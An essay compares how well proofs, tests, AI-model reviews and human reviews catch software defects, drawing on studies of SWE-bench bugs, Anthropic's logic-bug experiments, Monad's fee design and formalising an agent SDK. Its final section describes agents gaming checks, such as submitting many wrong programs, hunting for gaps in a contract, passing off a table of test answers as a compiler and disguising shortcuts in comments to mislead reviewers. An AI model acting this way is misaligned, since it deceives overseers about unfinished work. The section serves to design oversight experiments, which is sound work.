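A team that records whether each requirement is checked by a proof, a test or a person's judgement still needs to know which of these catches the most mistakes. Only a few projects have tried two methods on the same code to find out, and most of them either compared proofs with tests or used AI models as the reviewers.

### Proofs against tests

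In the project by Anthropic and Theorem, researchers reportedly planted seven bugs in the Python interpreter that Claude had proved to match a formal description. Random testing missed five of them, while the proof caught all seven. These figures are second-hand, but a perfect score for the proof would not be surprising. If a bug makes the interpreter depart from the description on even one input, no valid proof that the two match can exist. Only a bug that the description doesn't cover, such as one that slows the interpreter down, could get through. The result is therefore more informative about random testing than about the proof.

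Random tests often miss rare bugs. If a bug affects a share *ε* of inputs, *k* random tests will all miss it with probability (1 − *ε*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, give the example of a bug that affects one input in 10,000, which 1,000 tests miss about 90% of the time. About 30,000 tests would cut that to 5%, and a computer can often run that many in minutes. But the tests need correct outputs for inputs that nobody has looked at, so large-scale random testing also needs a general rule for what counts as correct.

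Amrollahi and colleagues also studied six bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from faults that developers of real Python projects reported and fixed. In each case, the project's tests accepted the faulty code, while a specification in Lean rejected it and accepted the corrected version. One bug was in SymPy, a mathematics library, in a function that lists the *derangements* of a list, meaning the rearrangements that leave nothing in its original place. The faulty code compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original one. For the list [1,0], it accepted [1,0] itself, because that differs from the sorted list [0,1] in both places. The specification amounts to this:

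```
∀ list p,   accepts(list, p)  →  p differs from list at every position
```

The researchers wrote these specifications from the bug reports, so they already knew what to look for. With the same knowledge, a developer could have caught the bug with a single test on an unsorted list. The specification covers every list, so it would also catch a different mistake of this kind later. However, a function that rejects every candidate would also satisfy it. The researchers chose the six specifications, which had a median length of 28 lines, from about 20 attempts. Some of the others relied on assumptions that did not hold in the rest of the project.

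Another experiment in the same paper is less favourable to proof. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote programs for 342 small Lean tasks that came with specifications. Of the 684 programs, 171 did not compile, the tests rejected 131 and 382 passed. Each model then tried to prove its passing programs correct or, failing that, incorrect. The models proved 66 correct and none incorrect, leaving 316 undecided, so the proof stage found no error that the tests had missed. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the undecided programs are probably correct. Newer models are much better at proofs and would settle more of the cases, but they would find few errors if nearly all the programs are correct.

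Tests also catch errors that proofs miss, as fuzzing did with the compression library in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, a verifier proved 49,280 obligations for 77,700 lines of code, but the proofs missed several critical defects. None of this shows what share of the defects in an ordinary project each method would find, because nobody knew the total.

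### Reviews by AI models

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways for a model to find logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow but usually doesn't crash. For example, an image library might decode a file into the wrong colours. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before the fixes for 21 known bugs in four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. Claude had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs in each. It succeeded if one of its inputs made the faulty and corrected versions behave differently.

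In half of the trials, Claude had to infer the intended rule from the code. In the other half, the researchers supplied it.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model writes an informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| The model helps to fuzz the program | 0 | 1 |
| The model directs symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |

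Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of concrete values to work out which inputs lead to which execution paths. When given the rule, Claude noticed 13 bugs while reading the code to apply this technique, but the symbolic execution tool confirmed only two of them.

The simplest methods, review and informal proof, did best. This does not show that review beats formal verification, because none of the four methods was a machine-checked proof of the whole program. The more important result is that review found nearly twice as many bugs when Claude was given the rule. This is evidence that specifications are worth writing even if nobody proves that the code meets them. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because Claude was given the very rule that each bug broke, while a real specification may contain hundreds of rules with no sign of which one to check.

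Better models also need the rule less. In ordinary reviews where the rule wasn't given, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. This progress is limited to rules that a reader can infer from the code. For example, no model can infer from a shop's program whether the owner wanted orders of exactly 100 euros to ship free.

Category Labs, the company behind the Monad blockchain, made a similar comparison on its own designs and code, using specifications written by its own verification engineers. Monad accepts transactions based on account balances that are a few blocks out of date, and carries them out later. To make sure an account can still pay its fees, the system reserves 10 units of currency in it. The original design checked this reserve only for the sender of a transaction. Bob could therefore send a transaction that ran code on Alice's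 account and emptied it, leaving Alice unable to pay the fee for her next transaction, which the system had already accepted.

The engineers found this flaw in July 2025 while writing a Rocq proof that took four person-weeks. Almost a year later, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same design document and missed the flaw, but it found another, subtler one that the engineers had found by reading the document.

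A later bug was in the C++ code and crashed a computer on Monad's test network. The company had proved the design correct but had not yet proved that the code followed it. Opus 4.8 missed this bug in repeated reviews. Given a formal specification of the function, it first produced a bogus argument that the code was correct, then found the bug when the engineers asked for a counterexample. That request may have hinted that there was a bug, so the specification might not be the only reason the model found it.

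Other results from Category Labs are mixed. Opus 4.6 missed a third bug in an ordinary review and found it while attempting a proof, but GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 found the same bug without attempting a proof. The company considers the sample too small for firm conclusions. It also reports that agents sometimes spend days trying to prove a false claim, but find a counterexample at once when asked for one. A team can therefore write the specification, have an agent look for counterexamples, and attempt a proof only if it finds none.

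In a looser version of this, the agent infers the rules itself. Anthropic had an agent read more than 100 Python packages, work out general properties that their functions should have, and test whether they had them. The agent found a real bug in a random-number function in NumPy, a library for numerical work, but its proposed fix was wrong, and the researchers had to trace the cause themselves.

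### Sixteen fixes from a formal model

Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 restate the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. According to Tolmach and Klaus, a couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, errors that depend on the order in which simultaneous tasks run.

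Some people who replied to Cherny's post took it as evidence that anyone can now verify software with a prompt, while others objected that nobody knew what the proofs had established. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but argue that finding them does not establish whether the code is correct. Claude wrote the formal model from its own reading of the code. If Claude left out the steps that handle a failed network request, every proof about the model could succeed while the real program mishandled such failures.

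Cherny's result does not show how much the formal step helped. Opus 5.5 might have found many of the same bugs in an ordinary review, and neither Cherny's account nor the work on SACEM included that comparison. It would be far easier to run now than it was for SACEM, because a team can give the same model the same code twice, once to formalise and once only to review.

### What human reviewers catch

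LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less* (2026) cites 2008 research by the software-quality specialist Capers Jones, who found that formal inspections detect 60–65% of latent defects, while most kinds of testing detect only about 30%. In a formal inspection, several people read the code closely, following a set procedure, which is very different from skimming a large change from an agent. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told LeadDev, "You cannot sit there and review code all day", because people get tired and start to approve everything.

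People miss errors in specifications too. The programmers in Kaufman's experiment missed about half of the incorrect postconditions, although these were brief, so we can't assume that people will catch most errors in a short text. This doesn't show that inspecting code works better, because the code inspection studies used different tasks, errors and time limits.

Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users about large projects for *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*. They found that proof had added to the work of review, because reviewers had to look at changes to the specification, the Dafny program and the code that Dafny generates from that program. People with a background in formal methods concentrated on the specification, while those with a background in software engineering concentrated on the code that would run. Tests and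 reviews mattered because they offered rare chances to catch a wrong specification.

One participant's example, a function called `applyDiscount`, shows how a specification can look finished before it is. The function takes a price and a percentage, and its contract guarantees only that the result is not negative. A comment in the example adds a missing condition, roughly that the result must not exceed the price. For a price of 50 and a discount of 20%, the function returns 10, which is correct if the caller wants the amount of the discount but wrong if the caller wants the new price, 40. Both answers satisfy the contract, even with the extra condition. Someone who tried the function once would probably notice the problem sooner than someone who read the contract.

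These are experts' accounts of their own projects, and the study did not count defects. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* also gives a favourable account without measurements. The company used Claude to formalise cryptographic arguments from a paper, and the work exposed a bug. Its staff found the Lean version much easier to check than the original arguments, especially with each English theorem displayed beside its translation. But they were comparing it with checking mathematics by hand, and checking a full protocol could still mean auditing a thousand lines of Lean.

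None of these studies is a controlled trial comparing people who check specifications with people who review the same agent's code changes. Such a trial may exist, but without one, the claim that specifications save human attention rests on line counts, expert opinion and experiments on models.

### How favourable the examples are

The people who ran these comparisons also chose the code and usually wrote the specifications. In several cases they already knew about the bug:

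| Comparison | Who wrote the specification or rule | Did they know about the bug? | Alternative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench bugs (Amrollahi and colleagues) | The researchers | Yes | The project's existing tests |
| Logic bugs (Pogorelec) | The researchers supplied it | Yes | The same methods without the rule |
| Monad's reserve design (Category Labs) | The company's engineers | No | Review by Claude |
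| Monad's C++ code (Category Labs) | The company's engineers | Yes | Review by Claude without the specification |
| Agent SDK (Tolmach and Klaus) | Claude | No | None |

When someone writes a specification already knowing about the bug, the comparison shows that the right clause exposes the bug, but not that anyone would have thought of that clause beforehand. Monad's reserve design is therefore the most useful case in the table, because the engineers stated the property before they knew about the flaw. But this case covers only one bug, and people chose to publish it because it was a success.

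The properties were also easy to state, such as "every accepted transaction can pay its fee", although proving that one took weeks. Category Labs later found in an internal review that the system was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily. This did not violate the property, because the remaining transactions could still pay their fees. The engineers could then state a second property that would have caught the problem, but they learned they needed it only from the review.

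The results also look better because experts wrote the specifications. The engineers at Category Labs had already written many Rocq specifications and could quickly write the right one for the C++ function. A product team that relies on an agent's draft would benefit less, particularly if the agent copied the rule from the faulty code.

### Accidental errors

There is good evidence that stating the intended rule separately from the code helps catch honest mistakes. Claude found more bugs with the rule than without it, and writing a specification exposed errors at Monad. Proof is most likely to catch more than tests when a fault depends on rare inputs or an unusual order of events, since even thousands of random tests may miss it. On small tasks with good tests, proof may find nothing that the tests miss.

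The stronger claim, that people catch more errors by checking a specification than by spending the same time reading code, has less support. It is most plausible when a short rule governs a lot of code, as with Monad's fees. It is least plausible for a function like `applyDiscount`, where the code is a few lines long and the main uncertainty is what the user wants. In that case, an agreed example with its expected result is better than reading either the specification or the code.

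### Defects that an agent has reason to hide

The bugs in these comparisons were ordinary mistakes or were planted by researchers. None came from an agent trying to get unfinished work accepted, which would have a better chance of getting a wrong program through. Suppose a contract rejects 90% of the wrong programs an agent might write. A single accidental error then has a 10% chance of getting through. If the agent cannot solve the task and submits ten different wrong programs, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, assuming the chances are independent. An agent that reads the contract and looks for gaps may need only one attempt.

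Tests have the same weakness, usually to a greater degree, because an agent can memorise their expected results. Requiring a proof that covered every input would have stopped the agent that submitted a table of test answers as a compiler, but a person who glanced at the code would also have seen the table. A human reader also noticed the random-number generator in the database that had stopped storing its data. Reading code can expose shortcuts that a proof would miss because nobody thought to forbid them in the specification.

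Reviewers who infer the intended rule from the code are easier to mislead. Claude's ordinary reviews in the logic-bug experiment worked partly because developers had tried to make their code follow the rule. An agent hiding a shortcut may describe it in a comment as the intended behaviour, and the reviewer may then adopt the wrong rule. A specification that people approved before the agent started does not depend on the agent's explanation. This is a good reason to expect specifications to help more against hidden defects than against accidental ones, as long as the specifications are strong enough and the agent cannot change them. No experiment has tested this directly.

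An experiment to compare these methods would not have to be very large. Researchers could give agents some ordinary tasks and some they cannot complete honestly, then have one group of people check specifications and proof results while another spends the same number of hours reading the code changes. If one group caught 50% of the defects and the other 65%, about 170 independent judgements per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Judgements by the same person are not independent, so the researchers would need somewhat more, but a few dozen reviewers in each group might be enough. They should report accidental and hidden defects separately, because a method that catches most of the accidental defects could still miss nearly all the hidden ones.
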